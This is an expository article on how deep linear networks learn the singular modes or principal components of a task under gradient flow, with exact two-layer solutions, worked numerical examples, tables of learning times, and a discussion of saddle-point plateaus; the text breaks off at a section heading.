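# Deep linear networks under gradient flow: the order and timing in which principal components are learned

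## What does it mean for a linear network to learn one principal component at a time?

A deep linear network is a neural network with no activation functions. It multiplies an input vector $x$ by a series of weight matrices to produce the output $W_L \cdots W_2 W_1 x$, where the number of matrices, $L$, is the network's depth. A product of matrices is itself a matrix, so a deep linear network can compute only what a single matrix can, but it trains differently. From small initial weights, the network learns the structure of the task in pieces, starting with the strongest, and the loss can stay almost flat between them. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, found exact formulas for this process under particular starting weights. Theorists have since used deep linear networks as a model of training that they can solve by hand. For example,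 Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks*, used them to study how a language changes as each learner passes it on to the next.

Researchers often call these pieces principal components, a name that is exact for some tasks and only an analogy for others. The claim that a network learns them one at a time is about the product of the weight matrices. It does not imply anything about individual hidden units or the rank of the final solution.

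### The loss and gradient flow

Suppose the training data consist of $n$ inputs $x_i$ with mean zero, each with a target $y_i$. The squared loss used here is half the mean squared error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert y_i - W x_i \rVert^2, \qquad W = W_L \cdots W_1 .$$

Multiplying out the square shows that the data affect training only through two matrices, the input covariance and the input-output correlation matrix:

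$$\Sigma_{xx} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i x_i^\top, \qquad \Sigma_{yx} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i x_i^\top .$$

The covariance describes how the input coordinates vary together, and the correlation matrix describes how each output coordinate varies with each input coordinate. Two data sets that share both matrices produce the same training path from the same initial weights.

Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Gradient flow is the limit of infinitely small steps, in which the weights follow a differential equation in time $t$. For layer $l$ the equation is

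$$\frac{dW_l}{dt} = (W_L \cdots W_{l+1})^\top \left(\Sigma_{yx} - W\Sigma_{xx}\right) (W_{l-1} \cdots W_1)^\top ,$$

where an empty product counts as the identity matrix. The middle factor measures the error that remains, and it vanishes once $W$ is the best linear fit. The outer factors are the other layers' weights. With the learning rate scaled to 1, time equals the step size multiplied by the number of steps, so at a step size of 0.01 one unit of time takes 100 steps. Real training uses finite steps, but many results for gradient flow carry over, as Cohen and Razin (2024), in *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks*, point out.

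### Modes

Most exact results assume whitened inputs, whose covariance is the identity matrix. Whitening is a common preprocessing step that multiplies each input by the inverse square root of the covariance, so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. Cohen and Razin derive the resulting loss, which up to a constant is $\frac{1}{2}\lVert W - \Sigma_{yx}\rVert_F^2$, half the sum of the squared differences between the entries of $W$ and those of $\Sigma_{yx}$. Training therefore fits $W$, the product of the layers' weight matrices, to the fixed matrix $\Sigma_{yx}$.

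The singular value decomposition splits that fixed matrix into independent parts. Take

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ -1 & -3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Applied to the unit vector $v_1 = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, it gives $4u_1$, where $u_1 = (1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$. Applied to the perpendicular vector $v_2 = (1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$, it gives $2u_2$, where $u_2 = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. So $M$ consists of two channels that do not interfere, one with gain 4 and one with gain 2:

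$$M = 4\,u_1 v_1^\top + 2\,u_2 v_2^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ -2 & -2 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The gains are the singular values, the $v$'s are the right singular vectors and the $u$'s are the left ones. Every matrix has such a decomposition, with mutually perpendicular $v$'s and mutually perpendicular $u$'s. A mode is one pair of left and right singular vectors of $\Sigma_{yx}$ together with its singular value $s$. The mode strength $a(t)$ is the amount of that mode in the product of the weights at time $t$. A network that had learned only the stronger mode of $M$ would compute the first matrix in the sum, and its squared error would be $2^2 = 4$, the square of the missing singular value.

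Modes can be easy to interpret. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) considered a network that predicts the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. In the version that Jarvis and colleagues describe, all four grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each item also has a property of its own. The singular values are then in the ratio $\sqrt{7} : \sqrt{3} : 1 : 1$. The strongest mode captures what all the items share, the next separates animals from plants, and the two weakest separate canary from salmon and oak from rose. A network that learns strong modes first will therefore distinguish animals from plants before it distinguishes the canary from the salmon.

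### When a mode is a principal component

Principal component analysis finds the directions along which a data set varies most. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (Kunin, Bloom and colleagues, 2019) defines the principal directions as the eigenvectors of the data covariance, in descending order of eigenvalue. Each eigenvalue is the variance of the data along its direction. Strictly, a principal component is the coordinate of the data along such a direction, but many authors also use the term for the direction itself.

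A linear autoencoder is a linear network whose target is its own input. In the usual design, a first matrix, the encoder, compresses the input into a few hidden units, and a second, the decoder, reconstructs it. Since $y = x$, the input-output correlation matrix is the input covariance. Its singular vectors are the principal directions of the data, and its singular values are the variances along them, so the network's modes are the principal components. The variances affect how fast the network learns each mode but not the mode's final strength. Reproducing an input means multiplying it by 1, so every mode the network learns approaches strength 1. Whitening the data would make all the variances equal, so they would no longer give an order in which the components are learned.

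White inputs have the same variance in every direction, so when the targets differ from the inputs, the modes are the singular directions of the map to be learned. If the targets are exactly $y = Mx$, their covariance is $MM^\top$, so their principal components are the left singular vectors of $M$, and the variance along each is the square of the corresponding singular value. For the two-by-two matrix above, the outputs have variance 16 along $u_1$ and 4 along $u_2$.

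### Why a linear map has nonlinear training

A network with one weight matrix and whitened inputs obeys $dW/dt = \Sigma_{yx} - W$. This equation is linear, and every mode approaches its final strength at the same relative rate. Starting from zero, each mode reaches half its final strength at $t = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$, whether its singular value is 4 or 1. Jarvis and colleagues accordingly find that a shallow linear network learns all its modes at once.

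A second matrix changes the equation. With one input, one hidden unit, one output and a target of 4, the loss is $\frac{1}{2}(4 - w_2 w_1)^2$, a polynomial of degree four in the weights. In general the product of $L$ matrices has degree $L$ in the weights and the squared loss has degree $2L$. The gradient-flow equations for the small network are

$$\frac{dw_1}{dt} = w_2\,(4 - w_2 w_1), \qquad \frac{dw_2}{dt} = w_1\,(4 - w_2 w_1).$$

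Each weight's rate of change is multiplied by the other weight, so two tiny weights barely change at first. As they grow, they speed each other up until the remaining error shrinks. From the same small start, a mode with a larger singular value grows faster, so the network learns the modes in order of decreasing singular value.

The loss is also non-convex. In the small network, the weights $(2, 2)$ and $(-2, -2)$ both give zero loss, while the point halfway between them, $(0, 0)$, gives a loss of 8. A convex function could not rise between two of its minima. Cohen and Razin give a general argument for networks of two or more layers. When all the weights are zero, every gradient is zero, and a convex function with zero gradient at a point has its minimum there. So unless the zero map is the best solution, the loss cannot be convex. The point of zero weights is then a saddle point, and starting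 close to it makes the first stretch of training slow. Deep learning theory often starts from the contrast between a network that is linear in its inputs and a loss that is non-convex in the weights. *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (2016) is one example.

### A running example

A simple example is a network with three whitened inputs, two weight matrices and three outputs. Its target map multiplies the first input by 4, the second by 2 and the third by 1, with no noise, so $\Sigma_{yx}$ is diagonal with singular values 4, 2 and 1. Both weight matrices start as $\sqrt{0.001} \approx 0.032$ times the identity, which gives every mode an initial strength $a_0 = 0.001$. Any other target with the same singular values would produce the same curves, provided the initial weights line up with its singular vectors.

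The loss starts just below $(16 + 4 + 1)/2 = 10.5$. If the network learned the modes strictly one after another, the loss would fall to 2.5 after the first, 0.5 after the second and 0 after the third, so the strongest mode accounts for about 76% of the loss. The steps are actually rounded because all three strengths grow from the start. The formula of Saxe and colleagues gives strengths of about 0.06 for the second mode and 0.008 for the third when the strongest has reached 2, half its final value. "One at a time" therefore describes when the modes are learned, and it is more accurate with smaller initial weights.

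### Components in the product and components in the hidden units

The timeline describes the product of the weights. For a two-layer network with whitened inputs, Saxe and colleagues write it as

$$W_2(t)\,W_1(t) = \sum_\alpha a_\alpha(t)\, u_\alpha v_\alpha^\top .$$

The singular vectors stay fixed and only the strengths change. This is exact if the initial weights already line up with the modes, and approximate if they are small and random.

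When a linear network learns one principal component at a time, its hidden units generally do not match the components one-to-one. In the two-mode example above, suppose one hidden unit has input weights $\sqrt{2}\,v_1 + v_2$ and output weights $\sqrt{2}\,u_1 + u_2$, and the other has input weights $\sqrt{2}\,v_1 - v_2$ and output weights $\sqrt{2}\,u_1 - u_2$. Each unit mixes both modes, but the cross terms cancel in the product, which is exactly $4u_1v_1^\top + 2u_2v_2^\top$. Rotating the hidden layer gives infinitely many such arrangements, all with the same output and the same loss.

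In *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually*, Bao, Lucas and colleagues (2020) explain that one can insert any invertible matrix after a linear autoencoder's encoder and its inverse before the decoder without changing the loss. An unregularized autoencoder with $k$ hidden units therefore finds the space spanned by the top $k$ principal directions, but generally not the individual directions.

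Small initial weights remove all of this freedom except a rotation of the hidden layer, as Saxe and colleagues show, and a rotation does not change the decoder's singular vectors. In the running example, an observer could recover the modes from the trained output matrix, because its singular values (2, $\sqrt{2}$ and 1) differ. In an autoencoder this works only during training, while the mode strengths differ. Once they have all reached 1, the decoder's singular values are equal and no longer distinguish any direction within the space.

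A penalty on the size of the weights keeps the strengths different. Kunin and colleagues add $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights to the summed reconstruction error, and prove that the decoder's left singular vectors are then the principal directions. At the optimum, a component with eigenvalue $\sigma^2$ above $\lambda$ has strength $1 - \lambda/\sigma^2$. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and eigenvalues 4, 2 and 1, the strengths are 0.875, 0.75 and 0.5. Individual hidden units can still mix components, because rotating the hidden layer does not change the penalty.

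To tie each unit to one component, Bao and colleagues penalize the hidden units by different amounts. The best solution then assigns the strongest component to the least penalized unit, the next strongest to the next unit, and so on, up to sign. Gradient descent finds the right subspace quickly but reaches this solution slowly, because the loss is nearly flat along the rotations that remain and the reconstruction error hardly changes. Bao and colleagues derive a lower bound on the condition number, the ratio of the steepest to the flattest curvature at the solution. With the best choice of penalties, the bound is 3 for three components with variances 4, 2 and 1, but about 583 for ten components with variances 10, 9, ..., 1. *PCAE* (2026) notes that such penalties do not extend to nonlinear autoencoders.

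### Order of learning and final rank

A network that learns modes in order does not necessarily end with a low-rank solution, meaning one with only a few modes. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Wendin and Altafini, 2025) treats the case where the hidden layers are at least as wide as the output and the data fully determine the map. In that case, the best solution is the whole target. In the running example, the product ends with all three modes and is close to low rank only before training finishes.

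A narrow hidden layer limits the final rank. With two hidden units, the network in the running example could represent only two modes. Saxe and colleagues note that the only stable outcome keeps the strongest modes that fit. In the example, these are the modes with singular values 4 and 2, and the loss would settle at 0.5.

Wide networks can also learn a low-rank map when the data don't fully determine the map, as in matrix completion, where the task is to fill in a matrix from some of its entries. Infinitely many matrices then fit the data perfectly. Cohen and Razin report experiments in which training from near-zero weights tends to find a low-rank one, even though the loss doesn't penalize rank. They attribute this to the staggered growth of the singular values, which gradually raises the rank of the product of the weight matrices.

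Training does not always pick the smallest matrix that fits, as Cohen and Razin show with a two-by-two example. Both off-diagonal entries are known to be 1, the bottom-right entry is known to be 0, and the top-left entry is free. Every exact fit has determinant $-1$, but gradient flow from balanced weights (weights for which $W_{l+1}^\top W_{l+1} = W_l W_l^\top$ at every layer) cannot change the sign of the determinant. If the determinant starts out positive, the loss can approach zero only as the free entry grows without limit. The product of the weight matrices then approaches rank one, relative to its size, while every norm of it diverges.

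## When is each component learned in a two-layer network?

Saxe and colleagues solved the two-layer case exactly in 2013. With whitened inputs and a small initial strength $a_0$, a mode with singular value $s$ reaches half its final strength at a time close to $\frac{1}{2s}\ln\frac{s}{a_0}$, so halving the singular value somewhat less than doubles this time. The derivation needs only two scalar weights because, when the network's weights are aligned with the task's singular vectors, each mode learns like a separate two-weight network.

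### Two weights and a conserved quantity

Consider a network with one input, one hidden unit and one output. Let $\lambda$ be the variance of the input and $s$ the average product of input and target, so that $\Sigma_{xx} = \lambda$ and $\Sigma_{yx} = s$. The mode strength is $a = w_2 w_1$, and gradient flow gives

$$\frac{dw_1}{dt} = w_2\,(s - \lambda a), \qquad \frac{dw_2}{dt} = w_1\,(s - \lambda a).$$

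The factor $s - \lambda a$ is the correlation between the input and the part of the target that the network doesn't yet fit. It reaches zero at $a = s/\lambda$, the ordinary least-squares regression slope. For whitened inputs, $\lambda = 1$ and the final strength is $s$.

Now multiply the equation for $w_2$ by $2w_2$ and the equation for $w_1$ by $2w_1$. Both right-hand sides become $2w_1w_2(s - \lambda a)$, so their difference vanishes:

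$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(w_2^2 - w_1^2\right) = 0 .$$

Both weights change during training, but the difference of their squares stays constant. This follows from a symmetry of the loss, since doubling one weight and halving the other leaves their product, and therefore the loss, unchanged. Saxe and colleagues derive the conserved quantity from this symmetry using Noether's theorem, which links continuous symmetries to conserved quantities. On a plot of $w_2$ against $w_1$, the weights move along a hyperbola until they reach the curve $w_1w_2 = s/\lambda$, where the loss is lowest.

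For full weight matrices, the same calculation shows that $W_2^\top W_2 - W_1W_1^\top$ stays constant. This matrix is zero for balanced weights, so weights that start balanced stay balanced. *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow* (2023) proves that the known conservation laws of linear networks are complete, meaning that no other independent quantity stays constant for every data set.

Small initial weights need not be balanced exactly, because growth makes a small imbalance unimportant. For example, if $s = 4$, $\lambda = 1$, and the weights start at $w_1 = 0.1$ and $w_2 = 0.5$, then $w_2^2 - w_1^2$ stays at 0.24 while the product $w_1 w_2$ grows to 4. Training ends at about $w_1 = 1.97$ and $w_2 = 2.03$, so $w_2$ goes from five times $w_1$ to only 3% larger.

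### From two weights to one equation

By the product rule, the mode strength changes at the rate

$$\frac{da}{dt} = w_1\frac{dw_2}{dt} + w_2\frac{dw_1}{dt} = (w_1^2 + w_2^2)(s - \lambda a).$$

If the weights are balanced and have the same sign, then $w_1 = w_2$ and both squares equal $a$. The two equations collapse into one:

$$\frac{da}{dt} = 2a\,(s - \lambda a).$$

If the two weights start with equal size but opposite signs ($w_1 = -w_2$), their product is negative and both shrink towards zero, where the gradient vanishes, so the network never learns the component. From any other starting point, it eventually does.

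This is the logistic equation, which ecologists use for a population that multiplies until it reaches the limit of its food supply. The simplest way to solve it is to follow the learned share of the mode, $p = \lambda a/s$, which rises from nearly 0 to 1. The share obeys $dp/dt = 2s\,p(1-p)$, and dividing by $p(1-p)$ gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = 2s .$$

The logarithm of the ratio of learned to unlearned therefore increases in a straight line with slope $2s$. Converting back to the mode strength gives the full curve:

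$$a(t) = \frac{s/\lambda}{1 + \left(\dfrac{s}{\lambda a_0} - 1\right)e^{-2st}} .$$

The mode is at half its final strength when the learned and unlearned shares are equal, which is when the logarithm crosses zero. It starts at $-\ln(s/(\lambda a_0) - 1)$ and rises at rate $2s$, so the half-learning time is

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{1}{2s}\ln\left(\frac{s}{\lambda a_0} - 1\right).$$

Saxe and colleagues give the whitened version of the curve and define learning time as the time a component's strength takes to grow from $\epsilon$ to $s - \epsilon$. The logistic curve is symmetric about its midpoint, so if $\epsilon = a_0$, their learning time is exactly twice the half-learning time.

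The curve is S-shaped because the factor $a$ limits growth at the start and the factor $s - \lambda a$ limits it at the end. While $a$ is tiny, the equation is close to $da/dt = 2sa$, so the mode grows exponentially at rate $2s$. In the running example, the mode with singular value 4 at first doubles every 0.09 units of time, and the mode with singular value 1 every 0.35. Growth is fastest when the mode reaches half its final value, where its speed is $s^2/(2\lambda)$. After that, growth slows as $s - \lambda a$ shrinks, and the remaining gap closes exponentially, again at rate $2s$. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, attribute the slow start and sudden rise to the layers amplifying each other's growth.

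### The three curves of the running example

With $\lambda = 1$ and $a_0 = 0.001$, the half-learning times are

$$\frac{\ln 3999}{8} \approx 1.04, \qquad \frac{\ln 1999}{4} \approx 1.90, \qquad \frac{\ln 999}{2} \approx 3.45 .$$

The table gives the strengths of the three modes over time. The last column shows how much of every mode a one-layer model starting from zero would have learned by each time.

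| Time $t$ | Strength, $s=4$ | Strength, $s=2$ | Strength, $s=1$ | One-layer model, share of every mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.054 | 0.007 | 0.003 | 39% |
| 1.0 | 1.708 | 0.053 | 0.007 | 63% |
| 1.5 | 3.904 | 0.336 | 0.020 | 78% |
| 2.0 | 3.998 | 1.197 | 0.052 | 86% |
| 2.5 | 4.000 | 1.834 | 0.129 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 4.000 | 1.976 | 0.288 | 95% |
| 4.0 | 4.000 | 2.000 | 0.749 | 98% |
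| 5.0 | 4.000 | 2.000 | 0.957 | 99% |

The climbs hardly overlap. The strongest mode goes from 10% to 90% of its final strength between $t = 0.76$ and $t = 1.31$, the middle one between 1.35 and 2.45, and the weakest between 2.35 and 4.55. Each climb takes $\ln(81)/(2s)$, regardless of the initial strength $a_0$. A smaller $a_0$ only lengthens the wait before the climb, with every tenfold cut adding about $2.3/(2s)$ to the half-learning time. With $a_0 = 10^{-6}$, the three half-learning times would be 1.90, 3.63 and 6.91. Saxe and colleagues (2018) show that the climb takes up a vanishing fraction of the total learning time as the initial strength goes to zero.

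Gidel, Bach and Lacoste-Julien (2019), in *Implicit Regularization of Discrete Gradient Dynamics in Linear Neural Networks*, turned this observation into a limit theorem. The half-learning times go to infinity as $a_0$ goes to zero, so the theorem uses $\frac{1}{2}\ln(1/a_0)$ as the unit of time. In these units, each curve approaches a sudden step from 0 to $s/\lambda$ at time $1/s$. Between the steps for modes $k$ and $k+1$, the product of the weights approaches the best rank-$k$ fit to the data. In the running example, the limiting steps are at 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The rescaled half-learning times are 0.30, 0.55 and 1.00 at $a_0 = 0.001$, and 0.275, 0.525 and 1.00 at $a_0 = 10^{-6}$, so the approach to the limit is slow.

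### From one mode to many

To apply the scalar solution to whole matrices, write the singular value decomposition of the input-output correlation matrix as $\Sigma_{yx} = USV^\top$. Suppose also that the input covariance has the same input directions, $\Sigma_{xx} = V\Lambda V^\top$ with $\Lambda$ diagonal, as is always true of whitened inputs. Now choose initial weights of the form

$$W_1 = R\,D_1V^\top, \qquad W_2 = U D_2 R^\top ,$$

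where $D_1$ and $D_2$ are diagonal and $R$ is any rotation of the hidden layer. Substituting these into the gradient-flow equations cancels all the orthogonal matrices and leaves

$$\frac{dD_1}{dt} = D_2\,(S - D_2D_1\Lambda), \qquad \frac{dD_2}{dt} = (S - D_2D_1\Lambda)\,D_1 .$$

Every matrix on the right-hand side is diagonal, so $D_1$ and $D_2$ stay diagonal and the singular vectors do not change. Each pair of diagonal entries satisfies the two-weight equations with its own $s$ and $\lambda$. In the running example, $U$, $V$ and $R$ are all the identity.

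If the weights aren't aligned, the equations contain extra terms that make different modes compete for the same hidden units, so the equations can't be separated this way.

Alignment and balance are separate conditions. Balancing a network's weights doesn't require the data, but aligning them requires the task's singular vectors. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) traces the exact solutions to Kenji Fukumizu, who assumed balanced weights in 1998, whereas Saxe and colleagues assumed aligned ones. In an appendix, they also solve the aligned case with unequal layers, so balance is a simplification in their theory. The short formula for $t_{1/2}$ requires both alignment and balance.

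### Why a one-layer model has no such order

In a model with one weight matrix, the strength of a mode is a single weight $b$, and gradient flow gives

$$\frac{db}{dt} = s - \lambda b, \qquad b(t) = \frac{s}{\lambda}\left(1 - e^{-\lambda t}\right) \text{ from } b(0) = 0 .$$

A mode's singular value determines its final strength but not the fraction of that strength learned by time $t$, which is $1 - e^{-\lambda t}$. Each mode approaches its target at rate $\lambda$ and reaches half of it at $t = \ln 2/\lambda$. With whitened inputs, $\lambda = 1$ for every mode, so they all reach half their targets at $t \approx 0.69$.

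The two-layer network learns more slowly than the one-layer model at first and faster later. At $t = 0.5$ it has learned about 1% of its strongest mode, against 39% for the one-layer model. It overtakes at about $t = 1.13$, because its remaining error now shrinks at rate 8 instead of rate 1. For the weakest mode, the two-layer network stays behind until about $t = 6.9$, when both models have almost finished learning.

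Learning the modes at different times can also make a network temporarily wrong about individual facts. In the task with a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, only the canary can fly. Suppose a two-layer network learned the modes strictly in sequence, with an output of 1 meaning "can fly" and 0 meaning "cannot". Its output for the salmon would be 0.25 after it learned the mode that all four items share, and 0.5 after it learned the mode that separates animals from plants. The output would return to 0 only after the network learned the mode that separates the canary from the salmon. Saxe and colleagues call such errors illusory correlations and compare them to children's false beliefs, such as that worms have bones. They prove that a one-layer model never makes these errors. If it started from zero, its output for the salmon would stay at 0, because the contributions of the modes grow in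 proportion and always cancel.

### The order follows the correlation, not the final weight

How quickly a two-layer network learns a mode depends mainly on the mode's input-output correlation $s$, because the rate in the exponent of the solution is $2s$. The final weight $s/\lambda$ affects the half-learning time only through the logarithm. For whitened inputs, the final weight equals the mode's singular value, so the network learns its largest weights first. It may not do so when inputs are correlated or have unequal variances. *On The Specialization of Neural Modules* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2024) uses this version of the solution to follow networks on tasks whose input directions differ in variance.

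Suppose a task has two uncorrelated inputs with variances 4 and 0.5. The first output is half the first input, and the second output is twice the second input. The final weights are then 0.5 and 2, but the input-output correlations are $0.5 \times 4 = 2$ and $2 \times 0.5 = 1$. Starting from $a_0 = 0.001$, the first mode reaches half strength at time 1.55 and the second at time 3.80, even though the second has the larger final weight.

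The mode that the network learns first reduces the loss by less than the mode it learns second. Learning a mode completely lowers the loss by $s^2/(2\lambda)$, which is 0.5 for the first and 1 for the second. The order depends on how fast the weights grow when they are near zero, and that growth rate depends only on $s$.

In this example, a one-layer model would also learn the high-variance input first, but for a different reason, because its rates are the variances. We can distinguish the two rules by swapping the variances and choosing targets that keep the correlations at 2 and 1. This table covers both tasks.

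| Task and mode | Correlation $s$ | Input variance $\lambda$ | Final weight $s/\lambda$ | Half-learning time, two layers | Half-learning time, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original task, first input | 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 1.55 | 0.17 |
| Original task, second input | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 3.80 | 1.39 |
| Exchanged variances, first input | 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 2.07 | 1.39 |
| Exchanged variances, second input | 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 2.76 | 0.17 |

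After the exchange, the two models learn the inputs in opposite orders. The two-layer network still learns the input with the correlation of 2 first, while the one-layer model starts with the input that varies more.

The choice of units can therefore change the order in which components are learned. Recording a length in centimetres instead of metres multiplies its unnormalized correlation with the target by 100, even though the underlying relationship is the same. Whitening the inputs removes this dependence on units.

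In a linear autoencoder $s = \lambda$, so one-layer and two-layer models both learn high-variance directions first, but only the two-layer model separates them clearly. With variances of 4, 2 and 1, a one-layer autoencoder that has learned half of the strongest component has already learned 29% of the next one and 16% of the weakest. When a two-layer autoencoder that starts from $a_0 = 0.001$ has learned half of the strongest component, it has learned only about 3% of the next one and 0.6% of the weakest. Gidel and colleagues describe the one-layer components as learned simultaneously, which is exact for whitened inputs. In general, the one-layer model learns components at different speeds but starts learning all of them immediately.

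### What the derivation assumes

The formula for the curve and the order of the half-learning times rest on these assumptions:

- **Two weight matrices and no nonlinearity.** More layers change the equation for $a$.
- **Squared loss on the whole training set,** with no penalty on the weights.
- **Gradient flow.** With finite steps the difference $w_2^2 - w_1^2$ is no longer constant. For step size $\eta$, one step multiplies it by $1 - \eta^2(s - \lambda a)^2$.
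- **Inputs that are whitened or aligned with the task.** The right singular vectors of $\Sigma_{yx}$ have to be eigenvectors of $\Sigma_{xx}$.
- **Aligned initial weights,** so that each mode has its own channel through the hidden layer.
- **Balanced initial weights,** with $w_1 = w_2$ in every mode and neither equal to zero.
- **A hidden layer at least as wide as the number of modes.** A narrower one cannot carry the weakest modes.
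- **A small initial strength.** The formula holds for any positive $a_0$, but the curve is S-shaped only if $a_0$ is below half the final strength.
- **Equal initial strengths across modes.** Each curve is valid without this assumption, but the order is not guaranteed, as Wendin and Altafini point out.

Even when all modes have the same initial strength $a_0$ and input variance $\lambda$, the half-learning time decreases as $s$ increases only when $s$ is above about $4.6\lambda a_0$, which is 0.0046 in the running example. A weaker mode starts so close to its final strength that the time to reach half of it is a poor measure of learning.

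Using finite steps changes the learning times little if the steps are small. *Convergence of gradient descent for learning linear neural networks* (2021) notes that proofs for gradient flow don't carry over directly to gradient descent, because finite steps break the conservation law. For aligned and balanced weights, however, Gidel and colleagues bound gradient descent's learning curve above and below by logistic curves with slightly different rates. At a step size of 0.01, their bounds put the half-learning time of the strongest mode in the running example between 1.02 and 1.13, compared with 1.04 for gradient flow.

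The condition on the inputs is harder to satisfy with real data. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) notes that earlier work concentrated on white inputs. Gidel and colleagues measured how far three image collections depart from each version of the condition, on a scale from 0 (satisfied) to 1. The inputs are far from white, with scores of 0.70 for the handwritten digits of MNIST, 0.68 for the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and 0.70 for a reduced version of ImageNet. They are much closer to being aligned with the task, with scores of 0.028, 0.030 and 0.17. The two sets of scores differ by factors of about 25, 23 and 4, not the two orders of magnitude that Gidel and colleagues describe, and the two measures use different normalizations. The aligned-input formula is therefore a reasonable approximation for the first two collections and a rougher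 one for ImageNet.

### Simulations from random weights

Real networks start from random weights, which are neither aligned nor exactly balanced. In their 2013 paper, Saxe and colleagues tested whether the formula still holds for such weights, using an artificial task with 32 items and 1,000 features per item. The inputs were 32 mutually orthogonal patterns. To generate each feature, they drew a value of $+1$ or $-1$ at the root of a binary tree and passed it down five levels of branches to the 32 items, reversing its sign with probability 0.1 on each branch. Items with a recent common ancestor therefore share most of their features, and the broadest divisions of the tree produce the strongest modes.

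For an average data set of this kind, the 2018 paper's formulas for such trees imply singular values of about 81 for the strongest mode and 19 for each of the sixteen weakest. The simulations used a learning rate of 0.0005 and an initial mode strength of $10^{-6}$. With those settings, the strongest mode should be half learned after about 225 passes through the data, and the weakest modes after about 880.

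Saxe and colleagues compared the analytical curves with simulations of two networks, a linear one with 32 hidden units and small random initial weights, and a nonlinear one with tanh activations. A nonlinear network has no single product matrix, so they projected the correlation between its inputs and outputs onto the singular vectors of the task. They plotted seven modes, ranging from the strongest to the 31st, which together cover every level of the tree.

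The analytical curves approximated both networks reasonably well. The authors also repeated the simulation from 100 random starts and measured how far each half-learning time lagged behind the formula's prediction. They attributed the delays to competition between modes that had not yet separated and, in the nonlinear network, to the flattening of tanh. *An analytic theory of generalization dynamics and transfer learning* (2018) found a similar lag in randomly initialized linear networks and traced it to the time the network's modes take to align with those of the data.

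This is good evidence that small random weights preserve the timeline in a linear network with orthogonal inputs. The evidence from the tanh network is weaker, since Saxe and colleagues warn that its close match probably depends on the task. A smaller simulation in their 2018 paper, with four items, seven properties and 16 hidden units, also started from small random weights and agreed with the formula, but it too used orthogonal inputs.

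Gidel and colleagues tested the theory on correlated inputs instead. They generated 1,000 data points in 20 dimensions from five underlying factors with variances 4, 2, 1, 1/2 and 1/4, plus a little noise, and trained one-layer and two-layer autoencoders with finite step sizes. They tracked the sum of the learned map's singular values, which should rise by 1 whenever the network learns a component. The sum rose in nearly distinct steps for the two-layer autoencoder, as the theory predicts, but not for the one-layer model. The experiment supports the timeline for finite step sizes and unequal input variances, but it does not test random starts because the initial weights were aligned with the data.

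## Why does learning pause between components, and what does depth do to the pauses?

Learning pauses when the weights come close to a saddle point, where the gradient is zero although some components are still missing. A missing component can grow only from the tiny amount of it already in the weights, so the loss stays almost flat until that amount is large enough to reduce it noticeably. In a two-layer network, the missing component grows exponentially during the pause. With three or more layers, it grows more slowly at first and then more suddenly, which makes the pauses longer and separates the learning of different components more clearly in time.

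### One family of saddle points for each set of learned modes

For one mode of a two-layer network, the gradients are proportional to $w_2(s - w_2w_1)$ and $w_1(s - w_2w_1)$. Both are zero only when the product $w_2w_1$ equals $s$, meaning the network has learned the mode completely, or when both weights are zero, meaning it has learned none of it.

The same rule holds for full weight matrices. Wendin and Altafini report from earlier work that wherever the gradient is zero, the product of the weights contains some modes at full strength and none of the others. With whitened inputs, the loss at such a point is half the sum of the squared singular values of the missing modes. The running example has three modes, so there are eight possible sets of learned modes, with losses of 10.5, 10, 8.5, 8, 2.5, 2, 0.5 and 0. Each set corresponds to infinitely many weight settings, because rotating the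 hidden layer changes the weights but not their product.

Only the complete set is a minimum. If a mode is missing, setting both of its weights to a small number $\delta$ changes its share of the loss from $s^2/2$ to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(s - \delta^2)^2 \approx \tfrac{1}{2}s^2 - s\delta^2 ,$$

which is lower. Setting them to $\delta$ and $-\delta$ raises the loss by about the same amount. The point is therefore a saddle, and every local minimum of the loss is also a global one.

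Close to such a saddle, the weights of a missing mode obey $dw_1/dt \approx s\,w_2$ and $dw_2/dt \approx s\,w_1$. Their sum grows as $e^{st}$ and their difference shrinks as $e^{-st}$, so the mode strength soon grows as $e^{2st}$. All the missing modes have been growing at their own rates since the beginning, so the second pause lasts only until the next strongest mode becomes large.

### The staircase in the loss

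In the running example, the loss starts at 10.49 and has fallen only to 10.27 by $t = 0.5$. It then drops steeply, but the later steps are hard to see. When the loss passes 2.5 at about $t = 1.23$, it is still falling at a rate of about 4 per unit of time, because the first mode is not quite complete and the second has already begun to contribute.

Much smaller initial weights produce real plateaus. The table shows when the loss stays within 1% of each saddle's value if every mode starts at $a_0 = 10^{-12}$.

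| Modes learned | Loss at the saddle | Time spent within 1% of it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.5 | 0 to 3.0 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 4.0 to 5.8 |
| 4 and 2 | 0.5 | 7.8 to 11.2 |

The path approaches only three of the seven kinds of saddle because all modes start at the same strength. If the mode with singular value 2 started much stronger than the others, the network could learn it first and pause near a loss of 8.5.

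### The path through reduced-rank fits

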